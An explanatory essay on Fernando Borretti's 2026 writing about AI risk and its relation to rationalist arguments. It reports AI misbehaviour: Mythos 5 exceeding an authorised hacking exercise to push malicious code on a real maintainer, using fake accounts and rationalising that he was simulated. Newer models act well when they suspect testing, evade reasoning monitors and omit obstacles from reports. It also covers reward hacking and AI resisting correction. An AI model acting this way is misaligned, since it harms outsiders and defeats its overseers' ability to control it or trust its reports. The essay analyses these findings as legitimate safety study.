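# Fernando Borretti on rationalism and the rationalist community's arguments about AI

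## The rationalist community, its case for AI risk, and Borretti's essays

Fernando Borretti is a programmer and essayist who, since the middle of 2026, has written mostly about artificial intelligence and what it may do to people. In *The Education of a Doomer* (2026), he explains how he went from being an optimist to being extremely worried. Writers around the website LessWrong had given some of the same reasons for worry years earlier. In *AI Alignment as a Thought-Terminating Cliche* (2026), he attacks a way of arguing about AI that he finds among people who build AI systems or work on their safety. Some of those people are rationalists in the LessWrong sense and many are not, so a criticism of one group may not apply to the other.

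The rationalist community is a loose group of people, gathered around LessWrong and related blogs, who try to improve human reasoning, starting with their own. Their rationalism has little to do with that of Descartes or Leibniz, who held that reason alone can give knowledge of the world. Many in the community worry about AI.

### LessWrong and the Sequences

LessWrong is a community blog and forum. It grew out of Overcoming Bias, a group blog that began in November 2006 and was written mainly by the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in early March 2009 and used his old posts as its first content, according to the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement. That movement tries to use evidence to work out how to do the most good, and it shares many members with the rationalists. Yudkowsky had arranged his posts in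 series to be read in order, which are together called the Sequences and later became a book. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander wrote regularly for LessWrong before leaving around 2013 to start his own blog, Slate Star Codex. In a personal summary of the community's ideas, Beshir describes it as now largely dispersed among several blogs and organisations, and nobody speaks for all of it.

Shared habits unite rationalists. One is to hold beliefs in degrees. A rationalist would rather say "70 per cent" than "I think so", and hopes that about seven in ten of the claims she makes with that confidence turn out true.

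Degrees of belief must then change with new evidence, according to Bayes' theorem. In the theorem's odds form, the new odds on a hypothesis equal the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Yudkowsky's 2003 introduction to the subject gives the example of a screening programme in which 1 per cent of women have breast cancer. The test is positive for 80 per cent of those who have it and 9.6 per cent of those who don't. The old odds are 1 to 99, and the likelihood ratio is 80 divided by 9.6, or about 8.3. The new odds are about 8.3 to 99, which makes the chance of cancer after a positive result 7.8 per cent. Most people guess far higher because they focus on the test's accuracy and forget that few of the women screened have the disease.

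The other habit is suspicion of one's own motives. In the 2007 essay *The Bottom Line*, Yudkowsky imagines someone hired to argue that a diamond is in box B. The arguer writes the conclusion at the bottom of the page, then fills in reasons above it. However good the reasons look, they had no part in choosing the conclusion, so the conclusion is only as reliable as whatever did. In another essay from that year, he describes "semantic stopsigns", words that people use to end a line of questions without answering it. His example is replying "God" when asked what caused the first cause.

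### The argument that AI could end in disaster

Yudkowsky's interest in AI is older than LessWrong. In 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), to speed up the arrival of superintelligence, meaning an AI much better than the best humans at almost all cognitive tasks. Within a few years he came to think such a machine would be dangerous unless someone first worked out how to make it safe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its best-known academic form in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The argument has four steps.

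1. High intelligence is compatible with almost any goal. Intelligence here means skill at finding actions that bring about some outcome, and nothing in that skill picks the outcome. Bostrom named this the orthogonality thesis. The stock example is a machine of enormous ability that wants only to make paperclips.
2. Most goals make power and survival useful. A system that wants paperclips, or cures for cancer, will get more of them if it has money and computers and if nobody can switch it off. It doesn't need any love of power for its own sake. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro made this point in 2008, and Bostrom later called it instrumental convergence.
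3. Human values are hard to specify or train in. Yudkowsky argued in 2009 that they have many parts and that leaving out one can ruin the result: a machine that valued pleasant experiences but had no notion of boredom might fill the future with a single pleasant moment, repeated. Training is no easy way round this, since it rewards what a system does and leaves open what the system is aiming at. Natural selection rewarded humans for having descendants, and humans invented contraception.
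4. A failure at superhuman level may be irreversible. Engineers normally learn from crashes. A machine that can outthink its makers, and whose goals differ from theirs, has a reason to behave well while it is weak and to resist correction once it is strong. There may be no second attempt.

If all four hold, whoever builds a superintelligence before solving alignment (the problem of making an AI pursue the goals or values people want it to) will lose control to it. Writers on AI call this loss of control disempowerment, though the word also covers gentler cases in which people hand over power by choice or under competitive pressure.

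Some steps in the argument are weaker than others. Orthogonality is a claim about what could exist, so it doesn't help predict which goals a particular kind of training tends to produce. The argument therefore depends mostly on the difficulty of instilling human values, which is partly an empirical question. Instrumental convergence applies to systems that plan towards a goal over time. A program that answers a question and stops has little use for power, but that is less reassuring now that companies sell agents that act on a user's behalf.

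Irreversibility depends a good deal on how fast AI improves. Hanson and Yudkowsky, the two main writers on Overcoming Bias, debated this there in 2008 and never settled it. Yudkowsky thought that one system could improve itself quickly enough to leave the rest of the world behind. Hanson expected improvements to spread among many competing firms, as they have with earlier technologies, so that no single project would get far enough ahead to take over.

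Yudkowsky's side of the case reached a general readership in September 2025, when he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that if any company or country builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone on Earth will die, whatever the builder's intentions. Much of their argument rests on how developers make modern AI. A training process adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs improve, and the developers can't tell from those numbers what goals the system has acquired. The book gives no date for the disaster, since Yudkowsky and Soares consider the outcome easy to predict but the timing hard.

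They call for a worldwide treaty to stop the race to superintelligence and put powerful computer chips under international supervision, with a threshold as low as eight of the best chips of 2024. As a last resort, governments would be ready to destroy a data centre that broke the rules. Plenty of rationalists think this goes too far. Some put the risk much lower, and some work at AI companies because they think careful people should be there when superintelligence is built.

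### From programming languages to language models

Borretti came to these questions from software. He introduces the article index on his site, borretti.me, with the words "Mostly tech". The index starts in 2015 with posts about the programming language Common Lisp. Other posts cover compilers, databases and text editors, and several are about spaced repetition, a way of memorising facts by reviewing them at growing intervals.

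His biggest project in those years was Austral, a programming language he introduced in December 2022. It uses linear types, which are rules that let the compiler (the program that translates source code into a form a machine can run) check that other programs handle resources like files and memory in the right order and never release the same memory twice. In LambdaClass' *Interview with Fernando Borretti about Austral*, he explains that he wanted a language small enough for one person to understand completely. He left out type inference, which lets a compiler work out details the programmer hasn't written down. He objects that the compiler can't distinguish a mistake from an instruction, so it carries the mistake forward and reports an error dozens or hundreds of lines away.

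A man with those tastes was likely to find neural networks unsettling, and his first long post about them shows some of that unease. *And Yet It Understands*, which Borretti published on 22 February 2023, three months after the release of ChatGPT, argues that language models really do understand what they write, and that nobody understands the models. Although people designed the training, the procedure that the trained network actually follows "was not intelligently designed but evolved", he wrote, and researchers couldn't yet turn it into something a human could read. Yudkowsky and Soares built on the same fact two years later.

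The post starts with InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT model with extra training in following instructions. That training was in English, yet the model also followed instructions in other languages. Borretti argues that it had formed a concept of what the English examples asked for and could reach that concept from another language. He contrasts this with the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment about a man who knows no Chinese but produces good Chinese answers by following a rule book. Borretti points out that a table listing a reply for every possible conversation would not fit in the universe, whereas GPT-3 takes up about 800 GiB. He argues that it can be that small only because it discards irrelevant detail. This is abstraction, which amounts to forming concepts.

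This rules out the idea that the model has memorised its answers. It is a weaker objection to Searle, whose rule book was a program and could be as compact as anyone liked. He claimed that following a program, however clever, is never enough for understanding. Borretti replies that past a certain level of performance for a given size, understanding is the simpler hypothesis. That is a fair reply to someone who doubts what the models can do, but Searle would have granted the performance and denied that it showed understanding.

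Borretti comes closest to rationalist writing when he appeals to "conditionalization", which he explains as the rule that the more evidence surprises you, the more you should change your mind. He says people who have to redefine intelligence every few weeks have a wrong model of the world and should drop it urgently. He then applies this to himself, saying he was wrong to be sceptical about deep learning (the training of large neural networks). He says a more rigorous thinker would have started paying attention around 2014, but he didn't until the general release of DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator.

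Borretti states the rule a little loosely. Conditionalization means setting your probability for a hypothesis to the one you previously gave it assuming the evidence was true. An improbable event therefore counts against a theory only if it was more probable on a rival theory. The winning numbers in a lottery draw are very improbable, but they should change nobody's beliefs, because they were equally improbable on every theory of how the lottery works. People who expected bigger networks to keep getting more capable had given what happened a much higher probability than the sceptics had, so Borretti's conclusion still holds.

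He is less rationalist in how he treats his opponents. By the end of the post he has decided that only "pride and vanity" remain on their side, although the Sequences advise readers to look for such motives in themselves first.

In an addendum, Borretti credits two other posts, *Simulators* and *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, with helping him see how a text predictor could come to have concepts. Both had appeared on LessWrong in 2022, though he doesn't name the site. So by early 2023 he was reading and learning from at least some of this circle's work.

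### The essays of 2026

For the next three years, he wrote about AI occasionally. He covered language model agents in January 2024, how he uses Anthropic's Claude in January 2025, and letting Claude play text adventures a year later. His tone darkened in mid-2026. The post openings in bubbles.town's *Fernando Borretti* feed include an attack on people who publish AI-written prose under their own names. Another, from *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass*, is about the hope of getting rich, perhaps at an AI company, before machines take all the work.

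In August he began to send his essays out as a newsletter. Borretti (2026) put out thirteen posts between 18 August and 21 November, and all but one (about a bug in his journal app) concern AI or the long-term future:

- 18 August, *AI Alignment as a Thought-Terminating Cliche*: people use the word "alignment" to avoid hard questions about life after superintelligence.
- 20 August, *Our Servants Will Do That For Us*: the technology that automates drudgery will automate meaningful work as well.
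- 26 August, *Futurism Is Always Extreme*: no rigorous model of the distant future gives a normal-looking result.
- 31 August, *On Inevitability*: superintelligence is not inevitable, and the belief that it is spoils the debate.
- 8 September, *The Education of a Doomer*: why he changed his mind about AI.
- 10 September, *The Other Road*: he would rather people used technology to enhance themselves than built a benevolent machine to rule them.
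- 10 October, *No Man Is an Island*: AI dissolves the communities that keep private intellectual work alive.
- 28 October, *We Won't "Just Hang Out"*: an endless holiday run by AI would undermine the company it depends on.
- 12 November, *Possible Futures*: a set of questions that sorts the outcomes, such as whether anyone reaches superintelligence and how many there are.
- 15 November, *Taking AI Seriously*: programmers giving advice about AI keep assuming that it will stop improving.
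- 16 November, *ASI as a Black Box*: the definition of superintelligence implies very little about what one could do.
- 21 November, *Re: Riemann*: his response to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis by a mathematician working with Claude.

Very little of this addresses rationalism directly. None of the hundred or so articles on his site or the posts in the newsletter has LessWrong, rationalism, effective altruism or cryonics in its title. In *The Education of a Doomer*, Borretti names Yudkowsky once, in agreement, when he writes that systems trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards behaviour that scores well, "work exactly like Yudkowsky says". He also gives half a sentence to cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope that later medicine can revive them, which has long had a following among rationalists. It was once the only way he could imagine living to see the distant future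 he had read about as a teenager.

In the alignment essay, Borretti criticizes many of the people building AI and many of those working on AI safety. The essay names no rationalists. Rationalists overlap with both groups, since Yudkowsky and MIRI did much to make alignment a field of research and people who came up through LessWrong now work at AI companies. But Borretti says his targets share a vision of solving alignment, building a superintelligence and letting it take over the world for our benefit, whereas people persuaded by Yudkowsky and Soares want work on building superintelligence to stop.

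## What Borretti accepts from rationalist thinking about AI

Borretti sounds most like a rationalist when he writes about forecasting. *Futurism Is Always Extreme* argues that rigorous thinking about the long-term future always leads to extreme outcomes and cannot, "by construction", produce a mundane one. For Borretti, rigorous thinking requires a model with a way of representing the state of the world and a transition function, a rule that takes one state and gives the next. The forecaster starts with the present state and applies the rule repeatedly.

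Borretti's own example starts from two premises: humans are currently smarter than computers, and computers are getting smarter faster than humans are. He concludes that computers will someday match human intelligence and then pass it, and that in the limit, given reasonable assumptions about physics, they will vastly exceed it. The model is too vague to predict when this will happen.

### Does a rigorous model have to end in extremes?

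Some invented numbers, not Borretti's, show how such a model works. Human ability stays at 100, while machine ability starts at 1 and doubles every year. Machines reach 64 in year 6, pass humans at 128 in year 7, and exceed a million by year 20. If the rule also caps machine ability at 90, machines still reach 64 in year 6, but they stop at 90 the next year and never catch up. This second model also has a state and a transition function, so it is rigorous in Borretti's sense, though its outcome is fairly uneventful.

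He could object that machines stuck at 90 have stopped getting smarter, which breaks his second premise. But if they instead close half the remaining distance to 90 each year, they go from 1 to 45.5, then to 67.75, then to about 79, and keep improving forever without reaching 90. Both premises stay true, yet computers never match humans. His conclusion needs a third premise, that there is no ceiling below human level.

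That premise is plausible. No known physical law sets a limit at that level, and machines have already passed it in parts of mathematics. In *Re: Riemann*, Borretti quotes the mathematician who proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, who wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". But this is evidence about the world, and the argument was supposed to hold "by construction", without needing such evidence.

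The essay contains a possible answer to the capped case, although Borretti doesn't discuss ceilings. He says only the ultimate future matters in an existential sense, meaning a state that the rule no longer changes. He claims there are only two such states, "heaven and hell". In heaven, uploaded minds live through a million subjective years every second, and computers built around stars dim whole galaxies. In hell, "we crash and go to zero". A world with machines at 90 would then be an intermediate state.

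The answer fails as it stands. The capped model settles at 90 and stays there, so 90 is a third stable state. Other models never reach a final state, such as those in which fox and rabbit numbers rise and fall forever.

A middle outcome might not last, though. Suppose a civilisation confined to one planet has a 0.1 per cent risk of extinction each year. Its chance of lasting a thousand years is about 37 per cent, and its chance of lasting ten thousand is about 1 in 22,000. If the risk never falls, extinction is eventually certain. To avoid this, the civilisation has to keep reducing the risk, perhaps by spreading to other stars, and that takes it some way towards Borretti's heaven.

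Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the effective altruist grantmaker Open Philanthropy, made a related point about economic growth in his 2021 essay *This Can't Go On*. Even 2 per cent annual growth would multiply the world economy by about 3 × 10^70 over 8,200 years, which is probably more than the number of atoms in the galaxy.

So Borretti is probably right that the present can't carry on forever, but that conclusion depends on assumptions about risk and growth, which imply very little about 2040. He seems to have become more relaxed about this. In *Possible Futures*, he asks whether AI will reach superintelligence or "fizzle out" with capabilities still worse than ours in places. The second outcome is roughly the capped case. He then asks whether AI would automate almost all jobs even then, which is a good question, because machines nearly as able as people and far cheaper would still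 change the world considerably.

### Advice that goes out of date

*Taking AI Seriously* makes a similar complaint about much shorter periods. Borretti has read years of blog posts in which programmers advise each other on living with AI, and most of them assume the technology will stay as it was when they wrote. They first said that tab completion is useful, but a human has to understand the whole codebase. Then they said that coding agents are useful, but their code needs aggressive rewriting, and later that it only needs review. The latest advice, which he marks "You are here", is that code was never the hard part and the real skill is talking to the customer. The first of the two predictions he adds is that writing code by hand will count as malpractice. The series reminds him of the propaganda of a state that is losing a war, in which each heroic victory happens a little closer to the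 capital.

Rationalists have a rule against this, which Yudkowsky called conservation of expected evidence in a 2007 essay. Your probability today must equal the average of the probabilities you might hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely you think each one is. A programmer might be 80 per cent sure that people will still review AI-written code in 2030, but see an even chance that next year's models will bring her down to 40 per cent. For 80 to be the average, she would have to go up to 120 per cent in the other case, which is impossible, so she should lower her estimate now. Borretti doesn't mention the rule, but people who have retreated in the same direction several times ought to expect to do it again.

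This is fairer when applied to predictions than to advice. Someone who has to release software this month needs to know whether to check the code, and advice that is correct now isn't a mistake just because it will later go out of date.

### Why he had been hopeful

In *The Education of a Doomer*, Borretti gives stagnation as one reason for his early optimism. He was born in 1994 and grew up when the near future meant thinner screens and cheaper solar panels. As a teenager he read *Engines of Creation*, Eric Drexler's book about building things atom by atom, and dreamt of mind uploading and interstellar travel. Many early rationalists had done the same reading in transhumanism, which aims to use technology to extend human abilities and lifespan. Language models made the future he had dreamt of feel close for the first time. He hasn't changed his mind about this, and he still wonders what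 anyone would have to look forward to in 2026 if GPT-3 hadn't worked. He doesn't present the dullness of the alternatives as evidence that AI is safe.

His other reason was the early language models, which seemed "immensely human" to him. They could explain eloquently why an act was good or bad under some moral system, and they were too weak to do much damage. He hoped alignment would turn out to be a normal engineering problem that people would solve by experiment.

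He probably took more comfort from this than he should have. Yudkowsky's side always expected a very capable AI to understand human morality, but worried that it would act on something else. Still, the language models were some good news, because people could now tell a machine what they wanted in ordinary words.

Borretti dates the change to about 2024, when reinforcement learning became the main way of improving the best models. Agents trained this way, he writes, "work exactly like Yudkowsky says". As a result the models have become far more capable, harder to understand and "increasingly misaligned as RL scrambles their brains in pursuit of reward", and serious incidents are more common and more consequential. He names no incidents. (He also came to expect that people would hand over control by choice, which is a separate fear.)

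### How reward and purpose come apart

In reinforcement learning, a grader assigns the scores, and it can only score what it can measure. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which gives points for hitting targets along the course. The program learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire repeatedly and never finished the race, but it scored about 20 per cent more than human players.

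More training can make this worse. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a coding model solves a hard problem honestly in 20 per cent of attempts but has a shortcut that fools the grader 60 per cent of the time. If it takes the shortcut in a fraction x of attempts, its average score is 0.2(1 − x) + 0.6x, or 0.2 + 0.4x. The score rises with x, so training pushes x towards 1, and the share of problems the model really solves falls from 20 per cent towards zero. Honest attempts score higher on average only if the grader learns to catch more than two thirds of the shortcuts that now fool it. On an easy problem, which the model solves honestly 90 per cent of the time, taking the shortcut would lower its average score. Failures of this kind should therefore be most common on hard tasks.

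An agent can also learn an unintended aim when the grader is perfect. In a 2022 experiment, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a game in which a coin always lay at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end. It had learned an aim that coincided with the reward only in training.

Yudkowsky emphasizes this second problem most, and his comparison with contraception also illustrates it. Borretti's phrase "in pursuit of reward" fits the first problem better. The difference matters in practice because a better grader would have fixed the boat race but not the coin. "Exactly like Yudkowsky says" is too strong unless the models have picked up aims of their own, and Borretti gives no evidence that they have.

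### Are the models becoming more misaligned?

The most detailed evidence comes from an accident in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise that required it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had given the model internet access and turned off its cyber safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm followed.

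Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the moment before the attack in a simulator. They added up to 16 clarifications to the model's summary of its earlier work, pointing out that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Mythos 5 still attacked in every sample, even with all 16. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it did so in 3 of 25 samples. Yet with a handful of these clarifications, it usually answered a direct question correctly, saying that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope.

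The model's arguments for going ahead were poor. The maintainer's project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, and the model often inferred from this that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers keep such a file. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this "motivated reasoning", and it resembles what the hired arguer does in Yudkowsky's *The Bottom Line*. They suspect that training favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish a task, but they had no details of the training and describe their evidence as indirect.

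All this fits the first half of Borretti's claim quite well. The task was hard, other routes had failed, and the model pursued the result at a stranger's expense. But its testers had asked for that result. The argument that AI threatens humanity with extinction requires a system with lasting aims that its makers didn't choose, and this evidence doesn't show one. Souly, Kirk and colleagues, in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, looked for something closer to that by checking whether models working as coding assistants in an AI company would sabotage safety research. They found no confirmed case in four frontier models, all older than Mythos 5.

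"Increasingly" is harder to defend. Järviniemi and colleagues also put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider:

| Developer | Model | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
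| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

The rate rose with each new OpenAI model, while Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 hardly attacked. Developers therefore seem able to make the problem better or worse. But the newer Claude models also suspected a test of their alignment much more often than Mythos 5, which considered the possibility in only 2 per cent of runs, so they may have behaved well because they thought someone was watching. GPT-6 Astra may have attacked because it thought there was nobody to hurt, since it wrote in 89 per cent of runs that its tools were returning fabricated results.

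OpenAI's own test ranks two of these models in the opposite order. OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond its authorised target in 48 per cent of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI designed this test after an incident involving the AI hosting company Hugging Face. Developers can more easily train away a failure they have already seen, which may be why GPT-6 Astra did so much better on this test than in AISI's scenarios.

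The November results don't settle it either. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* gives the new models about the same scores as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. The new models took fewer improper actions in simulated office work, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle, such as a missing file, that had blocked the job. Extra instructions in OpenAI's coding tool made these omissions much rarer. More worryingly, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) records more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra recognized it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. If that continues, good scores will become weaker evidence of alignment.

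Borretti is right that companies disclosed more serious incidents in 2026, but they had also begun to search for them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a first search that found three cases but missed a fourth, from January, which was not discovered until August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. This is only partly reassuring, because just 9.2 million of the transcripts showed enough sign of internet access to need a second look, so in most of them the model had little chance to harm an outsider.

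His claim that capabilities are growing faster than control has better support. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models to be low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written on behalf of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. But they agreed mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause such harm, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. Their review was light and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Still, if the risk is low because the models are limited, it will stay low only as long as they remain limited.

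AISI's simulations support the same conclusion. When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 stopped short of an attack, the main reason that appeared in their reasoning was a practical barrier. For example, Järviniemi and colleagues report that Mythos 5 failed to get an email account. A more capable model with the same inclinations would have got the account and carried on.

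## His objections to the reasoning: alignment by definition, inevitability and undefined powers

In *AI Alignment as a Thought-Terminating Cliche*, Borretti criticizes how people use the word "alignment" in arguments. His criticism would stand even if research on making AI reliably controllable were going well. The title borrows a term for a stock phrase that ends a discussion without answering the question. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton coined the term in 1961, in a study of political indoctrination in China.

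### An answer to every objection

The reasoning he attacks has three steps.

1. An aligned superintelligence would bring about what we want and prevent what we don't.
2. Every objection to a world run by such a machine describes something we don't want.
3. So the objection describes a machine that isn't aligned, and the remedy is to work harder on alignment.

In one of Borretti's examples, someone asks what happens to democracy when the state no longer needs human labour. The answer is that the AIs will be in charge and, since they are aligned, nothing bad will happen. He criticizes this answer as "completely irrefutable".

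He is right that the answer carries no information. Yudkowsky wrote in 2007 that someone who can explain any outcome equally well has no knowledge. The answer would be the same if famine or boredom replaced the end of democracy, so it can't help anyone judge which of them is likely.

Some arithmetic shows how the answer misleads. Suppose a researcher sees a 50 per cent chance that developers will learn to build a superintelligence that reliably does what its operator wants, and a 40 per cent chance that democracy survives if they do. If she uses "aligned" only for the first, alignment has a 50 per cent chance, but democracy is still in danger if it is achieved. If the word also covers democracy's survival, an aligned AI is safe for democracy by definition, but the chance of getting one drops to 20 per cent. Either usage is fine, but it is a mistake to combine the 50 per cent chance from the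 narrow meaning with the safety from the broad one.

Borretti compares faith in aligned superintelligence to a plan everyone would laugh at, which is to solve politics by finding the right dictator. This dictator "would select the right successor, so, by induction", the system would stay perfect forever. The induction works only if no succession ever fails. If each dictator has a 99 per cent chance of choosing well, the chance of getting through a hundred successions is about 37 per cent. An AI has an advantage over the dictators because it can copy itself exactly, and a system with a goal has a reason to make sure its successors keep that goal.

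In *Possible Futures*, Borretti (2026) points out that stars will shine for at least another 100 trillion years, and that a machine's values might drift over millions or billions of years of modifying itself. He predicts that LessWrong readers will say an artificial superintelligence (ASI) would obviously be smart enough to prevent this, "because ASI is magic". This is one of the few places where he criticizes the site by name.

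The jibe is partly fair, because his imagined opponents can explain why the machine would try to keep its values but haven't shown that it would succeed. It would need a risk of error below about 1 in 1.4 million per round to have an even chance of keeping them through a million rounds of self-modification. Computers already copy files more reliably than that, but self-improvement involves more than copying.

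### Is the concept incoherent?

For these reasons, Borretti suspects that the idea of aligned superintelligence is "incoherent and born of motivated reasoning". His argument supports no more than a suspicion. Programmers could misuse the word "correct" in the same way, dismissing every crash as something a correct program wouldn't do. Correctness would still be a coherent idea, but it needs a specification. The compiler for Borretti's programming language, Austral, checks how a program handles memory, but a program can pass that check and still be useless.

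A stronger case for incoherence would start from disagreement between people, as in a paradox that the Marquis de Condorcet described in the eighteenth century. Suppose one voter ranks three policies A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two out of three prefer A to B, two out of three prefer B to C, and two out of three prefer C to A. An AI ordered to do whatever most people prefer could not settle on a policy, because whichever it chose, most people would prefer another. But this only defeats definitions that appeal to the wishes of a whole population.

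The best reply to Borretti is to define alignment so that an AI could fail to have it, and *Possible Futures* gives two such definitions. An AI has intent alignment if it reliably takes only actions its operator would approve of, and value alignment if it acts on some impersonal system of values. The AI researcher Paul Christiano had proposed something close to the first in 2018, when he called an AI aligned with a person if it is trying to do what she wants. He allowed that such an AI might misunderstand her or make a serious mistake, so an AI that is aligned by his definition can still cause a disaster.

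Intent alignment can be tested, at least in today's models. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulated hacking exercises, Mythos 5 often tried to attack outsiders without authorisation, but Opus 5.5 never did. A definition that separates the two models this clearly has some content, even if suspicion of being tested explains part of the difference.

Neither definition settles his question about democracy. Governments have always needed people to work, pay taxes and fight, which gives ordinary people some power over them. If machines do all of this, the answer under intent alignment depends on who the operator is. A president who wanted to cancel the next election could use a perfectly obedient AI instead of needing thousands of officials and soldiers to go along with her. On Borretti's map of possible futures, a single intent-aligned superintelligence leads to a world state that depends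 on its operator's character, and a few such superintelligences lead to a concentration of power. He also describes a case in which an AI ends the world by following orders.

Under value alignment, the answer depends on the machine's values. A machine that valued self-government might protect elections, though voters could choose only what it allowed. Borretti also imagines a "night watchman" that only prevents dangerous rivals and would leave people to settle the future of democracy among themselves. In another of his examples, a utilitarian machine gives all species equal weight, calculates that 80 kilograms of cochineal insects produce more utility than an 80-kilogram human, and turns humanity into pulp. That machine would be perfectly aligned with its values. Someone has to choose the values before anyone builds the machine, and that choice is political.

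So the slogan is as empty as he says, but the narrower concepts aren't. He seems to have set his suspicion aside by November, since *Possible Futures* treats "Do we solve alignment?" as an open question. Others concerned about AI also separate survival from a good outcome. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025), a philosopher who co-founded effective altruism, argues that avoiding extinction and a takeover by misaligned AI isn't enough, because the future could still fall far short of what is possible.

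### The rationalists' own warnings

Yudkowsky's essay on semantic stopsigns describes almost exactly the habit that Borretti dislikes. In another essay from 2007, Yudkowsky suggests replacing the word "emergent" with "magical" and seeing whether the sentence loses anything. Borretti's "because ASI is magic" applies the same test to intelligence. To fix the habit, Yudkowsky proposes in a 2008 essay that people ban the disputed word for the rest of the conversation, so that each side has to say what it means. People who banned "aligned" would soon have to say whether they meant something like intent alignment or something like value alignment.

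People who know the rule may still break it. But Borretti wrote the evasive answers in his essay himself and attributes them to no one, so readers can't tell how often rationalists, or anyone else, argue this way.

He also says that the idea of benevolent disempowerment "goes back to the origins of alignment as an idea". Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* is the obvious text to check. He wrote it in 2004, about a decade before "alignment" became the usual name for the problem. He proposed that a superintelligence should work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together, then act where those wishes agree. Borretti is right that this gives a machine great power to act for our benefit, but wrong that it was meant to disempower us, since one of Yudkowsky's stated aims was to keep humankind ultimately in charge of its own destiny.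 Still, one may doubt that people are in charge when a machine acts on its prediction of what they would want.

The 2004 proposal is also open to Borretti's main complaint. A defender can tell anyone who dislikes the result that she would like it if she knew more, and then no objection from a living person counts. Yudkowsky worried about trusting the process blindly and considered giving a "last judge" the power to review and veto the outcome. He later concluded that the scheme was far too ambitious for a first superintelligence. He preferred a limited machine that would carry out a "pivotal act", a single task big enough to stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI.

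Borretti calls "pivotal act" a LessWrong euphemism for putting everyone under constant surveillance and destroying all GPUs, the chips that run AI. The joke has some basis, since Yudkowsky has used destroying the GPUs as an example. But in Borretti's version, a value-aligned machine performs the act and goes on to rule the world. A limited machine was supposed to perform it, making such a ruler unnecessary, at least for a while.

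### Is superintelligence inevitable?

*On Inevitability* (2026) is about a belief that makes alignment look like the only thing left to work on. Borretti admits the belief is easy to hold. Evolution can't plan ahead, so engineers can probably improve on the brain, and in the long run fast, cheap minds should outcompete slow, expensive ones.

His first objection to the claim that AI is inevitable is that it needs a date, because "inevitable" covers the whole future. Human extinction is inevitable on that scale too, if only because of thermodynamics, but nobody concludes that we should bring it about sooner. If someone says "within ten years", he replies that very few people are able to build it. He counts two frontier companies, both in the same city, which spend hundreds of billions of dollars and keep hiring each other's staff. He adds that only America and China are in the race, whereas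 Indonesia, Sweden and Switzerland all once wanted nuclear weapons.

The count leaves out Google, but the point still holds. It is stronger for the next few years than for the next few decades, because the cost of reaching a given level of AI keeps falling. If it fell by two thirds every year, a project that costs $100 billion today would cost about $400 million in five years and less than $2 million in ten. A lasting halt would also have to cover small clusters of chips and some research, which helps explain why Yudkowsky and Soares want such a low threshold.

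Borretti then addresses the economic argument, that nobody will leave a trillion-dollar bill lying on the ground. He answers that the money wouldn't go to us, since humans would lose control of the economy. This is a reason not to build superintelligence, but it won't stop an investor who expects to get rich before that happens. His better answer is that rich countries already give up valuable things out of caution, including nuclear power and a great deal of housing. He approvingly quotes the rationalist Scott Alexander, who joked that "We designed our society for excellence at strangling innovation" and that we have finally met a problem that calls for it.

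He answers the argument that China will build the AI if America doesn't by saying that China can also see the danger and has no wish to destroy itself. Suppose each country scores 0 if both stop, 10 if it wins the race, −10 if it loses and −100 if the AI destroys everyone, which happens with probability p once anyone builds it. A country that builds alone has an expected score of 10(1 − p) − 100p, or 10 − 110p, which is below zero when p is more than about 9 per cent. If both governments think the risk is higher than that, neither has a reason to break a halt. If they think it is 5 per cent, each has a reason to cheat, because building alone has an expected score of 4.5.

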